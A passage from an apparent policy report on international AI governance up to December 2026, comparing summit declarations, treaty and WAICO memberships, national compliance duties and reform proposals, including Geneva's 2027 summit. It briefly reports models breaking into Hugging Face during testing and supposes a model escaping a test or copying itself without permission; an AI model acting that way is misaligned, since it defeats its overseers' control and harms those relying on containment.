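The G7 also has a wider Friends Group, in which 57 countries support the Hiroshima process. But Bogen and colleagues found in January 2026 that companies from 13 of those countries were, or might be, ineligible to report, even though the G7 had invited their governments to support its code. The 13 were Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Six months later, seven of them signed the agreement for WAICO, China's new organisation. They had other reasons to sign, such as training and access to technology, and being able to report to the G7 would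 probably not have changed their decision.

The treaty's signatories are more accurately described as European than as rich. They include Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Moldova and Ukraine, which are not wealthy, and Georgia, which has also signed the WAICO agreement. Uruguay is the only signatory from Latin America, and no country in Africa or South Asia has signed. Mexico, Argentina, Peru and Costa Rica helped negotiate the text but had not signed by June 2026.

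Other countries can join only after the treaty is in force, and those that took no part in the negotiations also need an invitation approved by every existing party. Defenders of these rules could reasonably say that a human rights treaty loses its value if governments that jail their critics can join for the prestige. That argument doesn't apply to the questionnaire, because a company in Nairobi can explain how it tests its software whatever its government thinks about human rights.

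Several governments want wider participation. At the New Delhi summit, ministers from the Global Partnership on AI listed better access to the form among their priorities (GPAI, 2026). The G7's leaders have shown less interest. They met in Evian less than three weeks after version 2.0 launched, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

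## How far the texts, memberships and duties agree

Since 2023 governments have produced four sets of summit texts, two treaties and several national AI laws. The summit declarations have diverged, especially on risk. The groups of countries that signed overlap more than talk of rival blocs suggests. National laws place very different duties on companies, but those duties rarely contradict each other.

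### Four declarations, word by word

The counts below use the texts the UK and Australian governments published for Bletchley and Seoul, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the AI Impact Summit text from New Delhi. They exclude titles, footnotes and lists of countries. For Seoul, they cover only the leaders' declaration, without its annex.

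| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (approximate) | 1,135 | 680 | 810 | 890 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "Risk" or "risks" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Human rights" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "Voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Firmest verb about the future | "resolve to" | "will actively include" | "will keep addressing" | "will work to foster" |
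| Next summit in the series | "in 2024" | In France | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deadline for any other work | None | None | None | None |
| Duty to report on progress | None | None | None | None |

"Safety" and "risk" together appear about 26 times per thousand words in the Bletchley text, 18 times in the Seoul text, 6 times in the Paris text and never in the New Delhi text. The decline began with the Seoul text, well before the US administration changed.

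The last two rows hardly vary. No declaration obliges a government to report what it has done, and firm verbs usually introduce weak commitments. At Bletchley, governments "resolve" three times to cooperate or keep talking and once to support a network of scientific research. In Paris, they name four coming events at which they will "follow up on our commitments", and none is the next AI summit.

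Word counts are easy to repeat, but they can mislead. The Seoul ministers' statement, agreed by a larger group of governments one day after the leaders' declaration, uses "risk" or "risks" 22 times. If the table used that statement, concern about risk would appear to rise after Bletchley and fall sharply only in Paris. Two pieces of the ministers' work were also due before the Paris summit, the full International AI Safety Report and the proposals on risk thresholds, but only the report appeared.

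A government can also discuss a subject without using the expected word, or use the word for another reason. The New Delhi text has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", which some endorsers may have understood to include safety. In the Paris statement, two of the four uses of "safety" are in a sentence that praises the previous summits.

### Larger studies of AI principles

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations, and coded by hand which principles each one contained. They found no principle that appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

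The agreement was weaker than it looks from these figures. As Natorski notes in his review of the field, Jobin and her colleagues also found that the documents differed substantively in how they interpreted the five leading principles and expected people to apply them. Two organisations might both promise fairness, for example, while one means equal error rates for men and women and the other means that anyone can buy the product.

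Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with 200 documents. They confirmed most of the earlier ranking but added reliability and safety to the top group. Companies and government bodies had written most of the documents, and international organisations far fewer.

Both studies count documents, so they give a start-up's code of ethics the same weight as the OECD's principles. The 2019 collection also included no document that an African or South American country had written on its own. The consensus it found was mostly among richer countries, and many of the governments that have since joined the New Delhi Declaration or WAICO had no part in it.

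In a more interpretive study, Natorski reads texts from the UN, the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe, NATO and several summits, and finds three recurring assumptions: that AI opens a new era, that its spread is inevitable, and that it brings both opportunities and dangers. He illustrates these assumptions with quotations but doesn't count how often each appears, so another reader might choose different passages and see a different pattern.

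His three assumptions are still a useful test for the New Delhi Declaration, which came after his research. In the declaration, governments call AI an "inflection point" and expect it to shape the world of future generations, which fits the first two assumptions. They describe benefits in every section but never name a danger, so only half of the third assumption remains. Until then, texts that otherwise had little to do with each other had shared that assumption.

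### Who is on which list

Five lists of countries are long enough to compare: those for Bletchley, Paris, New Delhi, the Council of Europe's treaty and WAICO. Comparing them requires deciding whom to count in each.

- **Bletchley, 29 countries.** This includes New Zealand, which joined in 2024.
- **Paris, 57.** This is the list published with the AI Action Summit statement, without a duplicate entry for Estonia. It includes the Vatican. Copies of the list differ, and another version has Cambodia and Egypt but not South Africa, the United Arab Emirates or the Vatican.
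- **New Delhi, 90.** The AI Impact Summit list has 87 countries. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) adds Costa Rica and Guatemala, and Colombia joined later.
- **Council of Europe treaty, 47.** Twenty countries have signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and the EU signed for its 27 members.
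- **WAICO, 37.** These are the signatories that SESEC lists.

Each number in the next table is the number of countries on both lists.

| | Paris (57) | New Delhi (90) | Treaty (47) | WAICO (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley (29) | 23 | 27 | 13 | 4 |
| Paris (57) | – | 50 | 34 | 8 |
| New Delhi (90) | – | – | 39 | 19 |
| Treaty (47) | – | – | – | 1 |

The subject of the summits has changed much more than their participants have. Of the 29 countries that accepted the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

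Nineteen of WAICO's signatories, more than half, also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration: Brazil, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Mozambique, Myanmar, Oman, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, Tajikistan, Tanzania and Uzbekistan.

To judge whether 19 is a lot, one can work out how many countries two lists would share if membership of one had nothing to do with membership of the other:

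expected overlap = (size of first list × size of second list) ÷ 193

If WAICO's 37 signatories and the New Delhi declaration's 90 endorsers were chosen independently at random from the UN's 193 members, about 17 countries (37 × 90 ÷ 193) would be expected to appear on both lists. The actual number is slightly higher. The expected overlap falls to 14 when EU members are excluded, since all of them endorsed the declaration and none signed for WAICO. Outside the EU, WAICO's signatories were therefore more likely than other countries to endorse a declaration that the United States also endorsed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps.

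The same formula gives 9 shared signatories for WAICO and the Council of Europe treaty, but only Georgia has signed both. Part of this gap is strong evidence for two blocs, because any country may apply to WAICO and 46 of the 47 countries covered by the treaty have chosen not to sign up to it.

The absence of most WAICO signatories from the Council of Europe's treaty is much weaker evidence of division, because for now the treaty is open only to the Council's members and the countries that helped negotiate it. Of WAICO's 37 signatories, only Georgia and Serbia qualify, and one of them has signed both. Countries such as Kenya and Brazil can't currently sign the treaty, so their absence doesn't show whether they dislike it.

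### The countries on no list

No country is on all five lists, but fourteen are on four. Of these, Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya joined all three summit texts and signed for WAICO. Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine joined the same three texts and are covered by the treaty.

Seventy-three UN members are on none of the lists, although a different copy of the Paris list could change that figure by one or two. New Delhi accounts for 90 of the other 120. Bletchley adds 2 that are not on the New Delhi list, Paris another 5, the treaty another 7 and WAICO another 16. The Vatican is excluded because it is not a UN member.

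Thirty-two of the 73 are in Africa, so most African countries are on none of these lists. All of the Council of Europe's 46 members except Azerbaijan are on at least one.

Some of the 73 countries outside the five lists are large or involved in AI governance. Argentina belongs to the G20 and helped to negotiate the Council of Europe treaty. Qatar belongs to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain alliance. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended that meeting, including at least 43 of the 73 if all were UN members. Counting signatures therefore understates how many governments take part in talks about AI.

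It also overstates how much the signatories have accepted, particularly for the two treaties. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement in November 2026, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first country to do so. The Dutch record lists the EU as the only party to the Council of Europe treaty, so China and the EU may each still be the only party to the treaty they joined.

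China's foreign ministry now says the World AI Cooperation Organization has 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Mchunu doesn't name the thirty-eighth.

### Broad agreements without penalties

A comparison of the main arrangements supports the usual expectation that broad agreements demand little.

| Arrangement | Countries | Legal force | Who checks | Highest penalty |
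|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 may attend | None | Nobody | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | 90 | None | Nobody | None |
| Council of Europe treaty | 47 | Binding once in force | A conference of the parties | None |
| WAICO | 37 | Binding once in force | Its Council, if it adopts rules | None known |
| EU AI Act | 27 | Binding | The AI Office and national authorities | 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
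| South Korea's AI law | 1 | Binding | The government | About $20,000 |
| California's frontier AI law | Part of 1 | Binding | The state | $1 million per violation |

No law that carries a fine applies in more than 27 countries. The Council of Europe treaty falls between these laws and the summit agreements. Officials from the member governments will meet to judge how far each government has carried it out, which is more than any summit has arranged, but they can only recommend improvements.

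Counting countries understates the importance of California's law, however, because most of the leading American developers are based there.

### One model in five markets

Suppose a company in California has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $1 billion a year. It wants to sell a chatbot based on the model in the United States, the EU, South Korea, India and China. The model is above the computing thresholds in the EU, California and South Korea, so the strictest duties apply in all three. (The Chinese part is hypothetical, because the leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.)

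| Work | Where it counts | What the company must do again |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons | EU, California, South Korea | Little, if it meets the EU's requirements first |
| Safety framework | EU, California, and partly South Korea | A version to publish in California and a fuller one for the AI Office |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | EU | These follow EU requirements |
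| Marks on AI-generated content | EU, South Korea, India, China | Wording and technical format |
| Security assessment and registration | China | Nearly everything |
| Incident reports | All five | A separate report for each authority |

The most expensive work is the easiest to reuse across jurisdictions, since one good set of tests can support a company's reports in the EU, California and South Korea. Testing whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, for example, may need biologists, weeks of preparation and a great deal of computing. The EU's code of practice calls for such tests and normally for outside evaluators too. California requires the company to explain publicly how it assesses catastrophic risks but doesn't prescribe particular tests. South Korea requires the company to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to send the results to the science ministry.

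The company still has to make the three submissions, because none of these authorities automatically accepts another's approval. The safety institutes' joint guidance on testing should help, but it is only advice, and a regulator could ask for another test.

China's assessment covers different topics, many of them political. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it ought not to answer. Excellent results in tests on biological weapons would do almost nothing to help a model pass, and the EU's AI Office would learn very little about severe risks from knowing that a model had passed.

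India requires no test of the model before release. Its rules apply to the chatbot as a product, and the company has to label any realistic images or sound it produces. If the company also hosts what users create, it may have to remove illegal material within three hours of an official order. A team in California would be asleep for much of the Indian working day, so the company would probably need staff elsewhere just to meet that deadline.

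### Five reports about one theft

The rules are least consistent on incident reporting. Suppose a thief breaks into a company's servers and copies its AI model, but no one is hurt. In Asia, both general cybersecurity rules and the newer AI laws would apply.

| Place | Deadline | Would the theft count? |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 hours | Probably, if it affects the Chinese service and is serious enough |
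| India | 6 hours | Probably, if it affects systems that serve Indian users |
| South Korea | 24 hours | Probably, as a network intrusion |
| EU | 5 days, under the code of practice | Yes |
| California | 15 days | Only if it leads to death or injury |

The longest deadline is ninety times the shortest. More importantly, Chinese and Indian officials want to know about damage to networks, while the AI Office wants to know what the thief could do with the model. The company might not have to report the theft at all in California, even though it happened there.

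A careful company could meet every deadline by preparing one factual account in the first four hours and adapting it for each authority. But the authorities' statistics would not be comparable. If the EU recorded twelve incidents in a year and California recorded two, the difference could come entirely from how each defines an incident.

### Can any two rules not both be obeyed?

For the company in the example, none of these duties clearly contradicts another. If it meets the stricter of two deadlines, it also meets the looser one. It can block a video in India and leave it up in the United States, or put extra filters on the Chinese version of its chatbot. Even the American order in June that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models did not conflict with the AI Act, because the act does not oblige anyone to keep selling in Europe.

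A real conflict between legal duties is most likely for a Chinese developer. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The EU's AI Office has already sent requests for information to companies in Asia. If it ordered a developer in Hangzhou to hand over test records and the Chinese authorities refused permission, the developer would have to break either the Chinese law or the EU's AI Act. It could avoid future orders by leaving the European market.

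This would happen only if the AI Office counted as a law-enforcement body under Chinese law, the records were in China, and Chinese officials objected. They may prefer to let a successful company keep its European customers. No such case has become public.

Kurtz and Krawiecka go much further and call the European, American and Chinese frameworks "fundamentally incompatible", but their subject is machine identities, the accounts and passwords that AI agents and other software use inside a company. A bank whose agents work across three continents may well have trouble deciding where to keep the access logs and who may inspect them. That doesn't show that a developer cannot lawfully release one model in all three places.

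They also wrote before lawmakers postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems, so any conflict that depends on those duties has not yet arisen.

A comparison of written duties also reveals little about how strictly a regulator will enforce them. The example makes compliance look easier than it would be for a small firm, because a developer with $1 billion in revenue can pay for lawyers in five places. A firm with thirty employees would escape most of the frontier duties because its model would be too small, but it would still need labels in four markets and a security assessment in China. Even when the rules don't conflict, they can still discourage such a firm from expanding abroad.

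### Sorting the pairs

Biermann and colleagues' scale, from synergistic through cooperative to conflictive, also works for pairs of institutions. The table covers ten pairs of closely connected institutions.

| Pair | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Council of Europe treaty | Synergistic | The EU applies the treaty to companies through the act, and both use the OECD's definition of AI |
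| OECD principles and G7 code for developers | Synergistic | The OECD runs the reporting form for the code |
| EU AI Act and the network of institutes | Cooperative | The Commission is a member but need not use the network's methods |
| UN panel and International AI Safety Report | Cooperative | Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both, but nobody has divided the work |
| Summit series and UN Dialogue | Cooperative | The Paris signatories supported the Dialogue; the New Delhi text doesn't mention the UN |
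| WAICO and UN Dialogue | Cooperative | WAICO's members promise to support the UN's work, but no UN body oversees WAICO |
| UN Dialogue and American policy | Cooperative | The United States attends but opposes any step towards global rules |
| Council of Europe treaty and WAICO | Barely cooperative | They have one common signatory and no formal link, but no contradictory rules |
| WAICO and Pax Silica | Conflictive | None of Pax Silica's members in February signed for WAICO, and each sponsor wants its partners to depend less on the other |
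| EU AI Act and American policy | Conflictive | The EU enforces its rules on American companies, and the American government has threatened tariffs over European digital rules |

"Cooperative" overstates how well some of these pairs agree, because on this scale it includes pairs that simply avoid open conflict. The relationship between the UN Dialogue and American policy resembles the scale's own example of a cooperative one, the American position on the climate treaties.

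The treaty and WAICO are the hardest pair to classify. Their memberships barely overlap, which suggests conflict, but they cover different subjects. The treaty concerns what a government owes to people whom an AI system has harmed, and WAICO so far concerns training, technology and suppliers. Serbia could belong to both without breaking its commitments under either. If WAICO adopted a standard for AI in policing that left people no way to complain, the pair would become conflictive.

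The first pair is closer than the table can show. Norway, which is not in the EU, has also declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and duties to private companies. Like the act, the treaty exempts most research, but it covers tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If Norway ratifies the treaty, a company whose model escaped during a test might therefore face similar legal arguments in Norway and the EU.

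The table has two synergistic pairs, six cooperative ones and two conflictive ones, but these totals mean little. Its twelve institutions and policies could form 66 pairs, and a different choice of ten could easily produce more conflict or less. Most of the 56 pairs left out have so little contact that the scale hardly applies to them.

Giving each pair a single label also hides disagreements within the pair. The EU and the United States openly dispute who may regulate American companies, yet the European Commission and the American institute CAISI belong to the same testing network and contributed to the same guidance. The dispute also differs in kind from the one over plant genes, because an American developer can obey the AI Act without breaking American law.

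## Whether many forums help or harm

Having many forums can cause problems even when their rules don't contradict each other. Governments can avoid strict obligations by choosing between forums, and small countries may not have enough staff to follow them all. But if one forum fails, the others can continue the work.

### Forum shopping

Forum shopping harms cooperation when a government moves an issue out of an institution whose rules it dislikes, gets a result it prefers elsewhere, and leaves the first with rules that important countries ignore. Some of this has happened with AI, since China and the United States have both worked outside the UN when it suited them. Companies have also been selective, as when Meta signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul and New Delhi but refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

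Governments and companies have so far gained little by choosing among AI forums. The United States won enforceable patent rules by taking the issue of plant genes to trade talks, but a government that chooses one AI declaration over another gets only a different text. A company that sells in Europe must comply with the EU's AI Act whatever else it signs. The choice of forum would matter more if WAICO's members bought only products that met its technical standards.

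Weaker countries can also choose the forum that suits them, as developing countries did in 1983 when they obtained a declaration on plant genes from the FAO. Kenya is in the network of AI safety institutes and has signed the WAICO agreement, so it can learn about testing from the network and seek training places from WAICO.

### Do powerful states prefer fragmentation?

*The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), by Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, argues that powerful states keep international law fragmented because fragmentation lets them stay dominant without defending an openly unequal system. It describes four methods these states use, and AI governance offers examples of each, as well as exceptions.

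| Method | AI example | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Make many narrow agreements instead of a broad one | Washington deals separately with supply chains, exports and incidents | The EU put most of its AI rules into one act |
| Negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings | Each summit host starts again with its own agenda | The UN Dialogue meets every year, at least until 2027 |
| Avoid creating independent officials or courts | The United States voted against the members of the UN panel | China founded an organisation with a permanent secretariat |
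| Change forums when weaker states gain influence | China promotes the UN but put its own money and training places elsewhere | WAICO gives every member an equal vote |

Fragmentation hurts weaker states mainly by making it harder for them to trade support on one issue for concessions on another. Suppose Kenya wants cheap computing power and the United States wants many countries to adopt the same rules on reporting AI incidents. In a single negotiation covering both, Kenya and fifty similar countries could support the rules in exchange for the computing power. But if the United States handles computing through export deals and incident reporting through a channel with China, Kenya has much less to bargain with.

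That harm doesn't depend on anyone's motives, which are harder to establish. The Trump administration also prefers voluntary promises at home, so its dislike of UN bodies may come from a general dislike of regulation. The EU, which is influential in this field, keeps asking for common rules.

Smaller countries also add forums, and can do so to protect their role as diplomatic hosts rather than to gain dominance. In internal papers from 2025, released as *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), the Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA) warned that UN headquarters wanted to move digital policy from Geneva to New York. Gulf and other European countries were also trying to attract international organisations to their cities. The ministries recommended hosting an AI summit partly to protect Geneva's position.

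### Competition for investment

Many people fear that without common rules, countries will weaken their own to attract AI companies. A simple example shows when this would happen. Two countries compete for investment worth 10 units. The country with lighter rules gets all of it, and if their rules are the same, they split it equally. Strict rules also prevent 3 units of harm to the country that adopts them. Each cell gives country A's result first.

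| | B has strict rules | B has light rules |
|---|---|---|
| A has strict rules | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A has light rules | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each country is better off with light rules whatever the other does, so both choose them and end up with 5 when they could have had 8. But if lighter rules attract only one extra unit of investment, the money splits 6 to 4. A country that relaxes its rules then gains 1 and loses 3, so both stay strict. The argument therefore depends on how much money AI companies move in response to regulation.

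Governments sometimes act as if companies will go a long way to find lighter rules. The EU postponed its high-risk rules to make its companies more competitive, and India gave cloud companies a long tax holiday without requiring them to save water. Yet most of the leading American developers have stayed in California, which has one of the strictest frontier AI laws in the country. Developers need electricity, chips, skilled staff and customers, and the places with the lightest rules don't always have all of these.

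Fewer forums wouldn't end this competition either. To end it, countries would have to accept a binding minimum standard. A single forum that produced only declarations would leave them as free to undercut each other as they are now.

### The cost of attending

Small delegations have a simpler complaint about the money and staff that so many meetings require. In July 2026, a government that wanted to attend both the UN Dialogue and the WAICO signing needed people in Geneva on the 6th and in Shanghai on the 16th. The Swiss ministries' draft budget set aside 30,000 francs for travel to the New Delhi summit alone. A poorer country could send fewer people, but attending four or five such meetings a year would still be expensive.

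Staff time is probably a bigger burden than travel for governments that take part in many forums. If a ministry has three AI specialists, reading draft declarations takes them away from writing the country's own rules. This may help explain why so many African governments have signed none of the main AI texts, although visa refusals and lack of interest could also play a part.

Organisers can reduce the burden of attending several forums without merging them. The Swiss ministries planned to hold their summit next to AI for Good, the large annual conference of the UN's telecommunication agency, because many of the same people would already be in Geneva.

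### What separate efforts do well

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that summits will not produce global governance any time soon, and that rules will instead take shape where organisations use AI, such as banks, drug laboratories, city governments and hospitals. This approach makes sense for credit decisions, since a banking supervisor already knows how lending can go wrong. It works much less well for the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI was still testing them and no bank or hospital regulator would have been watching.

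The article also describes national AI rules as incompatible, which overstates the problem, because companies can usually comply with several sets at once.

Separate rules let governments experiment. European officials, for example, could learn from South Korea's earlier start with high-risk rules. But somebody has to record the results, and the UN panel says few AI governance instruments do so.

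A government that acts alone can also act quickly. India's amended rules on deepfakes took effect ten days after it issued them, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed two years after it opened for signature. But small groups can be slow too, as the safety institutes were in their work on joint guidance.

Having several forums has been most useful when one of them dropped a subject. The Paris and New Delhi summits did little with the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, but the EU adopted the idea in its code of practice and California did so in its law. The institutes kept testing models together after the United States stopped backing the International AI Safety Report. But no other group of governments finished the Seoul ministers' work on risk thresholds after the Paris summit dropped it.

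Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, recommends using this flexibility deliberately. Experts or regional groups would develop a solution in a small meeting, test it, and take it to a large summit once it had support. Countries such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland could promote it. The institutes' guidance on testing could follow this path, since a summit could invite countries outside the network to adopt it. Chatham House also warns that small meetings can reproduce the power inequalities of large ones, and that many efforts can't succeed without the United States and China.

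### One central body

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered a single central body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They thought its main advantages were that it would carry more political weight than scattered forums and be cheaper for countries to take part in. But it would be slow to set up, and hard to change if it became outdated or came under the influence of a few members. It would also face a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. They thought its effects on policy coordination and forum shopping would depend on its design.

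Events since then have tested several of these points. The UN Dialogue drew more governments than any AI summit, but it has no power to make rules, so wide membership alone doesn't bring much political influence. The worry about slowness looks justified, because diplomats took eleven months just to agree on how the UN panel and the Dialogue would work. The worry about rigidity applies less to the EU, which amended its AI Act within eight months of the Commission's proposal. But the EU has a parliament and majority voting, which no worldwide AI body is likely to get.

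The risk that a few members would dominate a central body deserves more attention now than it did in 2020. If such a body had needed American consent in February 2026, it would probably have avoided catastrophic risk, as the endorsers did in New Delhi. With several forums, the scientists could still publish their safety report and the EU could still enforce its rules.

Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one might be worse. Incident reporting looks suitable for such a body, because regulators could agree on what to report without agreeing about hiring software or copyright.

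### The view that rivalry matters more

Some people think institutions matter less than the rivalry between the United States and China. If leaders in both countries believe that the most powerful AI could decide a war or dominate the world economy, neither side will accept limits that might let the other get ahead, and voting rules and secretariats will make little difference. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected rivals to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them control over the rest. Such a threat requires good intelligence about data centres and the means to disable them, which summits cannot provide.

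Recent events give this view some support. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to chips three days before the two presidents met in November 2026. But rivals can reach agreements when they fear the same accident. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

Institutional design also matters once rivals want to cooperate. For example, the details of the incident channel between the United States and China remain unsettled. But most AI governance has little to do with this rivalry. Brazil and South Korea can compare their rules on lending software despite the contest over frontier models.

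### Two-track summits and a lasting secretariat

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposed detailed reforms to the summits a month before the Paris meeting. The memo, from the Oxford Martin School, has thirty authors, including Yoshua Bengio and several researchers at Chinese institutes, though not all thirty agreed with every recommendation. Under the proposal, governments with advanced AI industries would negotiate on the most capable systems in one track, with the leading companies taking part. A second track, open to many more countries, would discuss the benefits of AI.

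*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update published in July, renewed the proposal and found that the series still relied on informal arrangements.

| Recommendation | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two tracks with different members | Not adopted |
| A small team that stays on from one summit to the next | Not adopted |
| Hosts chosen two years ahead, by bids and regional rotation | Hosts known until 2028, but chosen informally |
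| A core group that plans the agenda over several years | Each host sets its own |
| Meetings between summits to check progress on promises | The institutes meet, but nobody officially checks the promises |

The core group would be difficult to agree on. The 2025 memo suggested fifteen countries and the EU: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The list includes no African or Latin American country, so governments that welcomed the wider agenda in New Delhi would have good reason to object.

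Switzerland isn't on the list either. Only members of the core group could bid to host, so the plan as written would have ruled out the Geneva summit. This is awkward because the same memo recommends neutral hosts so that both major AI powers will attend.

A secretariat would be easier to justify. It could keep a public list of promises and ask governments and companies what they had done to keep them. Outsiders now do this and get different answers. METR's list shows that twelve of the twenty companies published the framework they had promised in Seoul, but ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker that rated only six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six as falling short. The trackers used different standards, and because governments never agreed on a standard, companies can dispute either result.

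Political resistance is a bigger obstacle than money. Ten staff at 200,000 francs each would cost 2 million francs a year, a third of the estimated cost of the Geneva summit. But governments would have to give up some control, and future hosts would lose some freedom to promote their own industries. The United States would probably resist anything that looked like the start of a permanent global institution. The 2025 memo itself says that political will is harder to secure than a good design.

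### An inspection agency

In New Delhi, Sam Altman called for an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, inspectors count and measure it, and cameras and seals help them notice if anything moves between visits. If the figures don't match and the state can't explain why, the IAEA's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

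For AI, inspectors would most likely count chips. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and South Korea, takes an enormous number of them. A common chip, Nvidia's H100, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip

That is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, which would be hard to hide. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips were doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots came from a training run it had declared. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

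The comparison with nuclear material has limits. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, they would need only 2,900 chips, which could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. A thief can also copy a model without removing the original, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stock.

An AI agency would also lack the bargain that made nuclear inspection acceptable. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and China now offer AI to poorer countries without requiring inspections, so those countries have little reason to agree to any. The United States and China themselves would be even harder to persuade, because the US government rejects global governance, China would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and companies in both countries would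 fear for their secrets.

### Agreed red lines

A red line is an outright ban on a particular AI use or ability, such as launching nuclear weapons or helping people make biological ones. Governments that disagree about almost everything else might accept a few of these bans. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, presented the call at the General Assembly. Governments have not reached an agreement, and less than four weeks remain.

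Each line would need a definition, a test and a consequence. "No AI may copy itself without permission" is less clear than it sounds, because software companies routinely let automated systems start new copies of a program when demand rises. Governments would have to decide what counts as permission, how to test for the ability to self-copy, and whether a developer that finds it must stop work or only add safeguards.

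American officials oppose global AI standards, which makes a worldwide agreement unlikely for now. An agreement between the United States and China is easier to imagine, since the United States says the two countries have already agreed that AI should not take major military action by itself. Other countries could join later, but they would not have helped write the agreement.

### What Switzerland has settled

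The fifth AI summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and the safe and trustworthy use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will coordinate the preparations. Before the summit, the organisers plan to hold a series of events called Road to Geneva for governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

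Switzerland had to campaign for the 2027 summit, which other countries also wanted to host. The current host customarily helps choose the next one, so the decision was effectively India's. Swiss officials helped run one of India's working groups, planned a joint event at Davos and set aside 130,000 francs to secure the role. The Swiss president announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the summit and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, as Swissinfo (2026) reported.

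The main event will cost about 6 million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The ministries' papers put Britain's spending on Bletchley at about 43 million and France's on Paris at about 11 million. To save money, the ministries recommended inviting ministers instead of heads of government. This may also reduce the summit's influence, since leaders' involvement helped win commitments at earlier summits, according to the Oxford memo. In its August announcements, the government called the summit "high-level" but did not say who would be invited.

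The draft budget from December 2025 gives some idea of the priorities, with 305,000 francs for branding and 85,000, less than 2 per cent of the total, for about five working groups to prepare the substance. The comparison is a little unfair because the budget leaves out most officials' salaries. But it also has only 30,000 francs for the expenses of important outside speakers and panellists, enough for ten people at 3,000 francs each. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop where groups from five regions discussed how to pay for wider participation and hold governments to their promises.

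Sponsors can contribute more than 250,000 francs and help shape the programme around the summit. The government says their money won't influence the official agenda or the political results.

### Which proposals Geneva takes up

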